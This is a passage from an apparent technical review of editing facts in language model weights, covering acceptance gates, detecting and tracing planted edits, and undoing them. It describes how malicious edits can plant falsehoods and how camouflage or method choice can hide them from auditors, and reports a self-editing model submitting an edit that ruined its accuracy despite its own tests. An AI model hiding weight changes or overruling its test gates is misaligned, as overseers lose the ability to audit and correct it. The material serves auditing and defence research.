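Benchmarks cover abilities that the cheaper tests miss, but small differences in their scores can be due to chance. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, reduce this problem by giving both copies the same questions with the same random seeds. For each of m questions, let dᵢ be the score after the edit minus the score before. The average of these differences, d̄, has a standard error of

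SE = √( Σᵢ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (m(m − 1)) ).

Suppose the original and edited copies of a model answer the same 500 questions, and 30 answers go from right to wrong while 20 go from wrong to right. The score falls by 2 points with a standard error of 1.4 points, so the drop could be due to chance. If the two copies had answered different sets of 500 questions and each scored about 62%, the standard error would be about 3.1 points.

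Even a precise benchmark result covers only the skills the benchmark tests. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes this point about all tests used to protect a model's existing abilities during updates.

### An acceptance procedure

The procedure below combines these tests but leaves out entropy, because perplexity detects collapse whether or not the text repeats. It also checks that the edit worked, because on hard facts the corrected ROME formula avoids damaging the model but usually fails to write the fact.

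| Test | Reject the edit if | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator (ROME only) | it is below a tenth of its usual size | Illustration |
| Update norm | it is above ten times the median of 100 trial edits | Illustration |
| Edited fact | the bare prompt or most paraphrases do not produce the new answer | Illustration |
| Perplexity on 50 sentences | it is above 1,000 | Yang and colleagues' choice |
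| Perplexity on 50 sentences | it is more than 10% above the original | Illustration |
| 200 prompts about other subjects | more than 5% of right answers become wrong | Illustration |
| Chosen facts about the same subject | the model loses any of them | Illustration |
| Benchmarks, before release | the paired loss is above two standard errors | Statistical convention |

Benz and colleagues' edit placing China in Antarctica would fail the first checks, on the denominator and norm, because both values were off by a factor of about a thousand. If the maintainer skipped those checks, the fiftyfold rise in perplexity would still exceed both perplexity limits.

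Their edit that made Paris the capital of Germany had a normal denominator, norm and perplexity, so it would pass those tests. They did not report locality or benchmark results for it.

A calculation in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) shows how strict such a procedure has to be. The paper is about skills that AI agents store, but the reasoning applies to any update. Let π be the share of proposed updates that are beneficial, G their average gain and L the average loss from a harmful one. If the tests accept beneficial updates at a rate a and harmful ones at a rate b, accepting updates pays off on average only when

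πaG > (1 − π)bL.

Suppose 99% of edits are beneficial, each beneficial edit adds 1 unit of value, each harmful one removes 1,000, and the tests accept every beneficial edit. The tests must then reject more than 90% of harmful edits for the benefits to outweigh the harm. Two tests that each miss 20% of harmful edits will together miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same edits. The norm and perplexity tests both mainly detect collapse, so their misses probably overlap.

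### False edits that do no damage

None of these damage tests would reveal that the Germany edit is false, because they compare the edited model with the original and contain no independent information about Germany. The edited-fact test even counts Paris as the correct answer. The falsehoods that Chen and colleagues planted also left general test scores almost unchanged.

A reviewer therefore has to check the content of an edit separately, preferably before it is applied. A maintainer could require a reliable source for each new fact, a named person with the authority to request the change, and approval from a second person. The reviewer should also generate the edit from the approved triple, because finished weights supplied by the requester could contain a different edit.

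Youssef and colleagues propose research into training methods that would make a model lose its general abilities if someone edited it without a private key. They expect such methods to be hard to implement. Even if the methods worked, a dishonest person with the key could still write a falsehood into the model.

### Gates in models that keep learning

Checks like these matter more when a model receives updates throughout its use. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 include a gate, an automatic test that can block such an update.

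Before writing an edit, Huang and colleagues' method plans value vectors for the requested fact and for related facts that should change with it, and checks whether each vector makes the model produce the intended object. It refuses the edit if the requested fact fails or if more than one related fact does. A fact fails when its loss is above 1.4, which corresponds to an average probability per token below about 25%.

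The gate accepted 96.3% of 839 edit requests to Llama 3 8B. Counting refused requests, the share of edits that worked fell from 98.9% to 96.2%, but the two scores for preserved facts rose from 66.5% to 72.4% and from 57.2% to 63.8%. If every request counts equally, refusing 3.7% of them can directly raise a score by at most 3.7 points. Both scores rose by more than that, which suggests that the refused edits would have damaged facts from other requests. The team chose the gate's limits using the same model and benchmark, so these results are probably better than it would achieve on new data.

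In *STABLE*, Hoy and Celik (2025) test each update after training it but before merging it into the model. Each update is a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product can be added to the model's weights. The test uses one of three gates. The first measures lost accuracy on questions from earlier edits, the second measures lost confidence in the model's own answers (in bits per token), and the third measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions. If an update exceeds the gate's limit, the gate scales it down to fit, or rejects it if it would have to shrink to less than a tenth of its size.

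Each run made eight updates in a row to Qwen2.5-7B, and each setting had 12 runs. The next table counts the 84 decisions from the second update onwards. Its last column gives the average change in accuracy on the edited material, compared with the unedited model.

| Gate and limit | Accepted whole | Scaled down | Rejected | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 10% | 51 | 33 | 0 | +4.1 |
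| Accuracy, 7% | 43 | 41 | 0 | +5.0 |
| Confidence, 0.08 bits | 34 | 50 | 0 | +2.7 |
| Confidence, 0.06 bits | 23 | 59 | 2 | +1.8 |
| Divergence, 0.7 bits | 60 | 15 | 9 | +1.9 |
| Divergence, 0.5 bits | 42 | 25 | 17 | −2.5 |

The 40% improvement that Hoy and Celik describe as their best result is the sum of eight gains that average five points. Their tables don't support their conclusion that gating reduces forgetting, because the tables include no run without a gate. With the strictest divergence limit, the model ended up worse on the edited material than if it had never been updated.

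Fan and colleagues let Qwen3.5 models edit their own weights by writing code, without any training. In one version of the experiment, the surrounding software tested each edit once on maths problems that the model could not otherwise use, and the model then submitted or withdrew the edit. In its first eight sessions, the 27-billion-parameter model withdrew five edits and submitted three. Two of the three significantly raised accuracy on 490 new problems, from 57.2% to 61.3% and 63.8%.

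In an earlier version without that reserved test, a 9-billion-parameter model ran 18 tests of its own and still submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Because the models differ in size, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reserved test. It does show that running tests is not enough if the system making the edit can ignore the results. The larger model also made the final decision itself, so it could have overruled the reserved test.

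*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make updates removable. In a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, many exact values round to the same stored code. If neighbouring codes stand for 0.10 and 0.20, for example, a weight stored as 0.10 can move to 0.13 and still round back to 0.10. The method writes new knowledge by moving weights only within the range that rounds to their released codes. It keeps the update in a separate file, so removing it restores the released model exactly. In an 8-billion-parameter model, all 6.9 billion weights subject to this limit still rounded to their released codes after each of six updates.

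An update can still do harm despite this guarantee. Over one cycle of six updates, the HellaSwag score fell by 13.7 points, and Liu and colleagues say that test results for the released model do not apply to the updated one. A checksum of the released file would also still match after an update, so the update file needs its own signature and tests.

*Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes setting limits for edit success, locality and lost performance before an update, along with a plan for rolling it back. *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (2025) describes a system that logs every accepted change with its test results and lets an administrator revert it with one click. But those changes start as instructions in the prompt, and once the system has trained them into the weights, reverting an instruction would not remove what the weights have learned. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a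 survey of agents with persistent memory, found no weight-based system that could trace a behaviour to one update and revert only that update without repeating the whole training history.

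## Finding edits in a model of unknown history

The checks in the previous section compare an edited model with its original. A hospital that downloads a model from a stranger may not have the original or know whether anyone has edited its copy. What it can find out depends on whether it suspects a particular fact, has only the weights, or has the weights from both before and after the edit.

### Testing a suspected fact

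In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues looked for signs that an answer came from an edit rather than the original training. They gave the model a paraphrase of the fact and recorded the last layer's vector at the final token, along with the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. They trained AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple decision rules, on these numbers to separate edited from unedited facts. They used 126 training examples, half of them edited, and found that performance began to level off at about 50.

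They made 1,000 edits with each of four methods and kept only those that worked on a paraphrase. One method, MALMEN, like MEND, uses a hypernetwork, but it can write many facts at once. The table gives F1 scores in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged facts that were really edited) and recall (the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged). Guessing would score about 50%.

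| Method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |

ROME edits are easy to recognise because overfitting makes the new object unusually probable. MEND and MALMEN edits are harder to tell apart from unedited facts, because MEND also raises the probabilities for unedited facts and MALMEN only slightly raises the probabilities for edited ones.

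The main results don't include false-alarm rates, but precision and recall imply them if the test sets were half edited and half unedited. They probably were, since a control classifier for an unedited model had a precision of about 50%. The false-alarm rate is then

recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

For GPT-J, this gives a false positive rate of about 1% for ROME edits from zsRE, 9% for ROME edits from CounterFact and 38% for MALMEN edits from CounterFact. Even 9% is high when nearly all facts are unedited. If an investigator tested 10,000 facts and only one had been edited, a classifier with that rate would wrongly flag about 900 unedited facts.

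A classifier trained on one copy of a model also worked on a version further trained to follow instructions. For ROME edits from zsRE in GPT-2 XL, F1 was 95%, almost the same as before the further training. An investigator can therefore make practice edits to a public base model, train a classifier on them, and use it to examine a suspicious model derived from that base.

Edits were harder to detect when the training and test facts came from different datasets. F1 for ROME edits was still between 83% and 91%, but classifiers trained on MALMEN edits from zsRE scored only 25.9% on CounterFact in GPT-J and 6.8% in GPT-2 XL. With a balanced test set, an F1 of 6.8% means the classifier missed more than nine in ten edits. The researchers also assumed that the investigator knows which editing method the attacker used.

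*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that a similar classifier detects ROME and MEMIT edits in a newer collection of malicious edits.

Another test, Toketive, described in *The Tokens Remember* (2026), needs neither a trained classifier nor the original model. It gives the model the same question split into different tokens. For example, "Germany", normally one token, can be split into "Ger" and "many". Toketive searches for a version that brings back the old answer, which would show that someone changed the fact. This probably works because ROME and related methods attach a new fact to the key of the subject's last token, and a different last token produces a different key.

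### Sorting edits by type

A classifier that only detects edits can't tell a maintainer's correction from an attack. *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024) therefore trained classifiers to sort facts into six classes: corrections, misinformation, bias, offensive content, encouragement of harmful behaviour, and unedited facts. The paper calls this task knowledge editing type identification (KETI). It tested four models of up to 13 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, edited by fine-tuning one layer or by using GRACE or a method called UnKE, but did not test ROME.

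The classifiers' average F1 was 74.5%, and even the best one got 13.82% of its answers wrong. They had the most trouble recognising unedited facts, which they tended to label as edited, so false alarms would be common. Classifiers trained on one editing method usually kept more than 60% of their performance when tested on edits made with another.

This success may come mostly from recognising harmful content rather than detecting edits. The corrections came from zsRE, while many of the harmful examples came from a collection of harmful statements, so the classes differ in subject and tone. For edits made by fine-tuning, a classifier that saw only the question and the model's answer had an F1 of 75% to 82%. Logistic regression on the model's internal vectors did little better, at 77% to 84%. Reliance on content would also explain why the classifiers' performance depended little on how often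 the edits had worked, which Li and colleagues present as a strength.

### Reading the planted answer from the weights

These tests require a list of facts to check, but an investigator may not know what an attacker changed. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* introduces EditScope, which trains a model to output the planted object directly from an edited weight matrix.

EditScope adds five tokens with random vectors to the model's vocabulary and always uses them as the input. The input is meaningless and never changes, so any information about the edit has to come from the edited matrix. The researchers made separate edits to 600 facts covering 20 relations. They put each edited matrix into the model in turn and trained the other weights in the same layer until the model responded with the planted object. If an edit made Paris the capital of Germany, the correct output would be "Paris".

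They then tested EditScope on 300 new edits with the same relations and on 330 edits with 11 relations absent from its training data. The table shows how often EditScope produced the planted object, in percent.

| Model | ROME, seen relations | ROME, unseen relations | r-ROME, seen relations | r-ROME, unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 |
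| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 | 94.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

EditScope also produced the right object for more than 99% of MEND edits, which the classifiers had detected poorly. Its accuracy on MEMIT edits depended on the model, with 91.2% for Qwen2.5 and 66.2% for Mistral-7B on seen relations.

EditScope identified the right object for only 1.9% of AlphaEdit edits in GPT-2 XL and 2.8% in Llama 3. The researchers attribute this to weaker overfitting, which leaves the new object less prominent in the weights.

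To use EditScope, an investigator has to know which matrices the attacker edited and probably also which editing method they used, because the researchers trained EditScope separately for each method. EditScope is meant for investigators who lack the original matrix, but the main experiments seem to have made every training edit from the same unedited model. An investigator without that model would have to make the training edits to the suspect copy, which already contains the planted edit, while anyone who had it could simply subtract the original matrix from the suspect one.

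The object alone is also a weak clue, since "Paris" is the answer to many questions. To narrow the search, the researchers trained a logistic regression classifier to predict the edited relation from a compressed version of the matrix. With two possible relations, its accuracy was 92.4% to 99.4%. With 30, accuracy was 64.9% in GPT-2 XL, 57.2% in GPT-J and 26.6% in Llama 3, where guessing would give about 3.6%. Even after identifying the relation, an investigator would still have to find the subject.

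EditScope was trained only on edited matrices, so it would presumably predict an object for an unedited one too. Before relying on its prediction, an investigator needs evidence that somebody edited the matrix.

### Telling edited weights from unedited ones

Each row of a ROME update is a multiple of the same row vector. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the multipliers have the same sign, so the edit pushes most rows of the weight matrix in one direction. This makes the rows more alike. For example, the rows (1,0) and (0,1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (3,3) to both gives (4,3) and (3,4), which have a similarity of 0.96.

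*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* measures the average similarity over all pairs of rows in a weight matrix. For one relation in GPT-2 XL, edits increased this average more than 175-fold, and for one in GPT-J more than 25-fold. An investigator could therefore compare a model's layers and look for one with unusually high similarity. But in Llama 3, edits move about half the rows in one direction and the rest in the opposite direction, so the effects largely cancel and the average barely changes.

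A second test measures how much a model's text depends on the largest components of the matrix. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one components ordered by size, and a ROME edit tends to be concentrated in the largest ones. Removing these components can also reverse an edit. The researchers removed between 0 and 15 of the largest components, had the model continue 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages by five tokens each time, and counted the different continuations of each passage. GPT-J averaged 2.46 different continuations per passage with an edited matrix and 1.37 with an unedited one. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36.

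The paper gives no cut-off or false-alarm rate for either test. An investigator would have to use other layers, or models with a known history, to judge what is normal. The gap in Llama 3 is small enough that some unedited matrices might look edited.

Another possibility is to have a capable AI model read the weights as text. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested this on small models poisoned through training rather than through edits to facts. OpenAI's Astra flagged a model poisoned during its original training in all 10 runs, and one poisoned by later fine-tuning in 7 of 10. In the fine-tuned model, Astra mostly pointed to the weights for the end-of-text token and concluded that the training had taught the model to stop early. None of the AI models that read the weights found the hidden trigger or described the malicious behaviour.

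A ROME edit changes one matrix, while the fine-tuning made small changes to all the weights, so these results don't show how well Astra would detect an edited fact.

### Comparing two versions of a model

An investigator who has the weights from before and after a change can subtract one set from the other. If only one matrix differs, and the difference Δ has rank one, the change is very probably a single edit.

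Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, show that Δ also reveals whom or what the edit is about. In the ROME formula, each row of Δ is a multiple of (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where k is the subject's key and C describes the keys already in use. Because C is symmetric,

(C⁻¹k)ᵀC = kᵀ,

so multiplying Δ by C leaves a matrix whose rows are all multiples of the subject's key.

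In the earlier two-dimensional example, C had rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the edit for the key (1, 0) gave a Δ with rows (−1, 0.5) and (2, −1). Neither row of Δ is parallel to the key, but the rows of ΔC, (−1.5, 0) and (3, 0), both are.

A key is a list of numbers that doesn't directly reveal the subject's name, so the investigator needs a list of possible subjects. They insert each name into a generic sentence such as "The mother tongue of … is", compute its key in the original model, and choose the name whose key is closest in direction to the rows of ΔC. They don't need to know the wording of the edit, because a subject produces nearly the same key in different sentences.

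For MEMIT, which writes many facts together, the update from the first section can be rearranged as

Δ = R(I + K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and K₁, as before, holds the subjects' keys. Multiplying by C₀ on the right removes the final C₀⁻¹, so each row of ΔC₀ is a weighted sum of the subjects' keys. These rows make up the row space, the set of all vectors that can be built from them. The rank of Δ normally equals the number of edits, N. Singular value decomposition then gives N perpendicular directions that span the row space, and the score for a candidate key is

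ρ = ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖,

where the columns of V are those directions. A key inside the row space scores 1, and a key perpendicular to it scores 0. The investigator takes the N highest-scoring names.

Sun and colleagues tested this method, which they call KSTER, on GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with a list of 2,000 possible subjects. It found the right subject of every ROME edit, though there were only 30, five for each model and dataset. For batches of 10, 50 or 100 edits made with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, it found 93% to 100% of the subjects. Someone who has both versions of the model can therefore easily trace AlphaEdit edits, on which EditScope fails.

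For comparison, the researchers also tried to identify the subjects from changes in the models' outputs, without using the weights. With 100 edits, this method found 86% to 96% of the subjects in GPT-J but only 43% to 69% in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

KSTER has to rank the right name above all the others on a list, but expanding the list from 2,000 names to 10 million reduced recall by no more than 3%. Because the method returns as many names as there are edits, a recall of 95% also means that 5% of the returned names are wrong. If the list doesn't contain the real subject, the method still returns a name.

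KSTER also assumes that the investigator knows the editing method and its settings. The requirement for C is easy to meet, since an estimate from 100 text samples worked about as well against MEMIT as the usual 100,000. The requirement that the two versions differ only by edits is harder to meet. In the news summariser described earlier, the extra training may hide the edit's row space.

### Recovering the question and the old answer

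Once the investigator knows the subject, they can look for the question. An edited model is usually almost certain of its new answer, so the entropy of its next-token probabilities drops sharply on the edited prompt. Sun and colleagues give each candidate prompt the score

(H_before − H_after) / H_after,

where H is that entropy in the original and edited models. They used a list of 1,000 prompts. For MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the correct prompt came first in 35% to 57% of cases and was in the top 20 in 94% to 99%. For zsRE, whose prompts are complete questions, it came first in only 4% to 40% and was in the top 20 in 55% to 90%.

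Some failures to find an edit happen because the edit itself was poor. An edit about where the band Anaal Nathrakh was formed also made the model more certain about prompts such as "The headquarters of Anaal Nathrakh is in", so the prompt used for the edit ranked 17th.

An auditor can use the recovered facts to check a publisher's account of an update. If a company says it corrected the names of three prime ministers, the rank of Δ should be three and the recovered subjects should match. Sun and colleagues suggest that regulators could use their method this way, and that platforms could require edits to be auditable.

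The same calculation can expose private information. Suppose a model has memorised Alice's phone number, and its developer uses an edit to remove the number before releasing a new version. Anyone who kept the old version can subtract one version's weights from the other's, use the difference to find Alice's name and the prompt about her phone number, and ask the old model for the answer. Without the edit, an outsider would have had no particular reason to ask about Alice.

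In tests with 100 MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the full procedure recovered 32% to 35% of the original answers on the first attempt and 74% to 81% within 20 attempts. For zsRE, the figures were 7% to 28% on the first attempt and 42% to 65% within 20. These were ordinary facts from public datasets, so the tests don't measure how much private data a real release would leak. Taking down the old version would not help against someone who has already downloaded it.

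Toketive poses a related risk because it can sometimes recover the original answer from the edited model without the old version. Its user must already suspect a particular fact, whereas KSTER can pick out Alice from a long list of names.

### Hiding an edit from an investigator

Sun and colleagues also propose a defence called subspace camouflage, which mixes the keys of unrelated subjects into the update. For a single ROME edit, the camouflaged key is

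k̃ = k + β(‖k‖/‖d‖)d,

where d is the average key of several decoy subjects and β sets the strength. The new update is

Δ′ = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k̃)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̃)ᵀk).

Multiplying Δ′ by k still gives v* − Wk, so the edit works as before, but the rows of Δ′C now point along k̃.

In a simple two-dimensional example, C is the identity, the key is (1,0) and the gap is (−1,2). With the decoy key (0,1) and a strength of 5, k̃ is (1,5) and Δ′ has rows (−1,−5) and (2,10). Both rows lie nearly along the decoy key, so an investigator would name the wrong subject. But this edit also changes the output for the decoy key by (−5,10), whereas the ordinary edit leaves it unchanged.

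Like the faulty formula in ROME's original code, this formula mixes two keys, so the update can become very large if the keys barely overlap. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that excessive camouflage increases the update's size, and answers about the decoy subjects gradually got worse once the camouflage strength reached 3.

With 100 CounterFact edits made to Llama 3 8B using MEMIT, camouflage at a strength of 5 moved the true subjects from an average rank of 51 to 394 among the 2,000 candidates, where perfect identification would give 50.5. Efficacy stayed at about 95%. At a strength of 7, the average rank was 634, but with AlphaEdit the efficacy fell from 94% to 46%. At the same strength, comparing the two models' outputs found none of the subjects, compared with 66% without camouflage.

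Sun and colleagues designed camouflage to protect people's data, but an attacker could use it to hide a falsehood from an auditor. They prove that no one can tell whether Δ contains camouflage by examining only its singular structure.

The published tests of the classifiers and EditScope mostly use standard edits that nobody tried to hide. An attacker who knew about these tools could choose AlphaEdit to avoid EditScope, or MALMEN to make a classifier less reliable. Further training after the edit might also disguise the change in the weights.

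Camouflage is weaker for a single edit, and a single edit may be all an attacker needs. With ROME on CounterFact, even a camouflage strength of 9 moved the true subject only from first place to an average rank of 17. An auditor could check the 50 highest-ranked names by hand, though the average rank comes from only five runs.

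## Undoing a write

The simplest way to undo a write is to reload a saved copy of the weights and confirm with a checksum that every weight is the same as before. If the edit changed only one matrix, a copy of that matrix is enough. In GPT-2 XL, that copy takes about 20 megabytes at 16 bits per weight.

A log of the update takes even less space, because 8,000 numbers describe a whole ROME edit to GPT-2 XL. Subtracting Δ from the edited matrix restores the original, apart from rounding error. This error is usually tiny, but it matters if the edit made the weights very large. One common 16-bit format can store only multiples of 0.5 between 512 and 1,024. If an edit adds 1,000 to a weight of 0.3, the stored result is 1,000.5, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 0.5.

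### Removing one edit from a sequence

A maintainer can undo a sequence of logged edits by subtracting them in reverse order. Subtracting only an early edit often fails, because the editing method calculated the later edits for a model that already contained it.

The two-dimensional example of sequential editing shows the problem. The first edit, for the key (1,0), had a Δ₁ with rows (−1,0) and (2,0). The second, for the key (0.6,0.8), left a matrix with rows (0.6,0.8) and (0.8,−0.6). Subtracting Δ₁ now gives

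[ 1.6  0.8 ; −1.2  −0.6 ], with rows (1.6,0.8) and (−1.2,−0.6).

This matrix returns (1.6,−1.2) for both keys. The output for the first key has not gone back to its original (1,0), and the second edit no longer works.

The reliable way to undo an edit is to restore the original matrix and repeat every other edit. In the example, this gives a matrix with rows (1.24,0.32) and (−0.48,0.36). It returns (1,0) for the second key, as intended, and (1.24,−0.48) for the first, as it would have without the first edit. At two seconds per ROME edit, repeating 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL would take a little over half an hour. The maintainer needs the original weights and a list of the edited facts, not just the update matrices.

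### Removing the largest components

A hospital with an altered model of unknown origin may have neither a copy nor a log. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* proposes a method that needs only the edited matrix. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … ,

where the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … run from largest to smallest. Since ROME edits tend to be concentrated in the largest components, the researchers removed the first k and kept the rest, without any training.

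Suppose the original matrix is the 3×3 identity, written diag(1,1,1) to list its diagonal entries, and an edit changes it to diag(10,1,1). Removing the largest component leaves diag(0,1,1), which erases the original 1 along with the edit. The layer now returns zero for the key (1,0,0), whereas before the edit it returned the key itself.

The method also works only if the edit is larger than anything the matrix already contained. If an edit turns diag(20,1,1) into diag(20,10,1), removing the largest component deletes original content and leaves the edit in place. Removing the second-largest component as well would delete the edit, but also more of the original content.

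The researchers tested the method on 310 separate ROME edits from CounterFact. They counted an answer as restored if the model's next token matched the original model's. The table shows the results, in percent, using the number of components that restored the most answers.

| Model | Components removed | Original answer restored | Planted answer remains | Some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
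| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9 | 26.1 | 11.0 |

Edits made with r-ROME gave almost the same results. In Qwen2.5, the treatment failed to remove the planted answer in about a quarter of cases, so a hospital could not assume that it had worked.

The models differ because the edit is more concentrated in some than in others. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component points in nearly the same direction as the update matrix, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and removing it alone restored 87.1% of the answers. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20 for the largest component and 0.37 for the second, and removing one component restored 5.5%.

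### Why removing an edit is easier than restoring the old answer

Restoring the original answer is harder than removing the planted one, because any other token can displace the planted answer, but restoration requires the original token to become the most probable. Each component that the method removes also mixes the edit with original content, as in the diagonal example. After reversal, GPT-J's continuation of "Perfil is written in" began with "C++" instead of "Spanish", though the planted answer, "Greek", was gone.

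The test is also lenient, because it counts an output as restored if only its first token matches the original. Many of the original continuations don't begin with a fact. The unedited Qwen2.5 continued "Bruce Fairbairn passed away at" with "the age of", so the reversed model only had to produce "the" to succeed. After reversal, Llama 3 wrote that Tim Tebow plays "for the New York Jets", which also counts as a success even though the original had written "for the New York Mets".

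The researchers also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the edited and original models' next-token predictions. Removing 15 components reduced it from 6.04 to 0.01 in GPT-2 XL, from 10.07 to 0.60 in Llama 3 and from 8.99 to 1.53 in Qwen2.5. These averages come from prompts about the edited facts, so they don't show whether the model's other answers returned to what they were before the edit.

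To test general ability, the researchers compared edited copies of Llama 3 with the same copies after reversal. On six language tasks, including MMLU, the reversed copies scored about as well as the edited ones, and their scores varied less. Reversal therefore does little visible harm beyond any done by the edit. The comparison doesn't show a full recovery, because its baseline is the edited model.

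Removing the largest components is still likely to do some harm to an unedited model. In the detection test described earlier, it also changed some continuations in unedited models, so a hospital that used it on a clean model as a precaution would alter the model's text with no benefit.

### Other editing methods and larger numbers of edits

MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit each change several matrices, and the researchers removed components from all the changed matrices. For MEND, removing one component from each matrix worked best. It restored 74.4% of answers in GPT-2 XL and 71.0% in GPT-J, and almost none of the planted answers remained. But removing a second component reduced the share of answers restored in GPT-J to 11.0%.

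This sensitivity is a practical problem because the researchers found the best number by comparing the results with the original model's answers, which a hospital without the original can't do. The hospital could check some facts it is sure about, but it would have to guess which number suits the rest.

AlphaEdit's null-space constraint makes its edits less prominent in the largest components. The best result for undoing a single AlphaEdit edit required removing 475 components from each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 of 4,096 in Llama 3.

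The researchers also reversed 1,000 edits at once. They wrote the facts either in a single batch or in ten successive batches of 100. The table gives the highest percentage of original answers restored, with a dash where they report no result.

| Method and model | Single edits | One batch of 1,000 | Ten batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | – | – | 81 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | – | 59 | 59 |
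| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 75 | 67 | – |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 55 | 47 | 49 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 64 | 63 | 62 |

How easily edits can be reversed depends more on the model and the editing method than on the number of edits. MEMIT edits became somewhat harder to reverse in large batches, while the results for AlphaEdit hardly changed. Writing the facts in sequence made little difference.

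### Undoing chosen edits and keeping the rest

Removing the largest components undoes good edits along with bad ones. A hospital might want to remove one false claim about a drug and keep 99 corrections. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case. The method requires the edited model and a list of the facts to undo, but not the original model or a list of the edits to keep.

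The method changes only the largest components (256 in GPT-2 XL and 512 in the larger models). It multiplies each entry of their singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, then rescales each vector to its original length. For example, gates of 0.1 and 1 turn the vector (0.6,0.8) into (0.06,0.8), and rescaling gives about (0.07,1.00). All gates start at 0.9. Equal gates cancel out in the rescaling, so training starts from the unchanged edited model.

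Training then adjusts the gates to reduce

λ₁ KL(P_ref ‖ P_rev) + λ₂ · average of ‖(W_dom − W′_dom)kⱼ‖².

In the first term, P_rev is the gated model's prediction for a paraphrase of each fact to undo, and P_ref is a reference model's prediction for the same paraphrase. Since the original model is missing, the reference is the edited model with all of its largest components removed. The second term limits how much the layer's output changes for every token except the last one of the subject's name. W_dom is the sum of the largest components before gating, W′_dom is the sum after gating, and kⱼ is the key of token j. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the terms. Without the second term, agreement on kept ROME edits from CounterFact fell from 74% to 23% in GPT-2 XL.

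Jiang and colleagues compared the gates with re-editing, which uses AlphaEdit to write the reference model's answers back into the edited model. They made 100 edits to each model and then undid 50 of them. The target is the edited model for the facts to keep and the original model for the facts to undo. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of prompts on which the next token matched the target's, followed by the divergence from the target, where lower is better.

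| Model, method and dataset | Kept, re-editing | Kept, gates | Undone, re-editing | Undone, gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, CounterFact | 85 / 0.11 | 74 / 0.50 | 85 / 0.13 | 96 / 0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME, CounterFact | 91 / 0.05 | 84 / 0.24 | 76 / 0.28 | 76 / 0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT, CounterFact | 77 / 0.38 | 55 / 1.63 | 59 / 0.72 | 59 / 0.62 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, zsRE | 47 / 1.30 | 77 / 0.22 | 99 / 0.19 | 97 / 0.39 |
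| Llama 3 8B, ROME, zsRE | 86 / 0.75 | 87 / 0.44 | 61 / 0.30 | 73 / 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT, zsRE | 47 / 2.38 | 49 / 2.67 | 38 / 0.65 | 47 / 0.78 |

Neither method is clearly better. Re-editing kept more of the other edits on CounterFact, while the gates usually kept more on zsRE, where several facts can share a subject. Each score averages only two runs, which sometimes differed widely.

Re-editing looks like a better choice than the gates for a hospital that has found a single falsehood. When Jiang and colleagues undid one ROME edit at a time in Llama-2-7B on CounterFact, re-editing kept 98% of the other edits and restored 89% of the original answers, while the gates kept 93% and restored 86%.

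The scores in the table come from paraphrases. On the exact prompts used for the ROME edits from CounterFact, the gates restored the original next token in 59% of cases in GPT-2 XL, 49% in Mistral-7B and 46% in Llama 3. Without the gates, the edited models gave that token at most 5% of the time. An edit that seems to be gone when a user rephrases the question can still reappear when the user types the exact prompt used for the edit.

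Jiang and colleagues defend scoring only the next token by arguing that it largely determines the rest of the output. To test this, they made edited models begin with the original model's first token. The tokens after it matched the original's only 37% to 57% of the time, so a correct first token is weak evidence that the whole answer has been restored.

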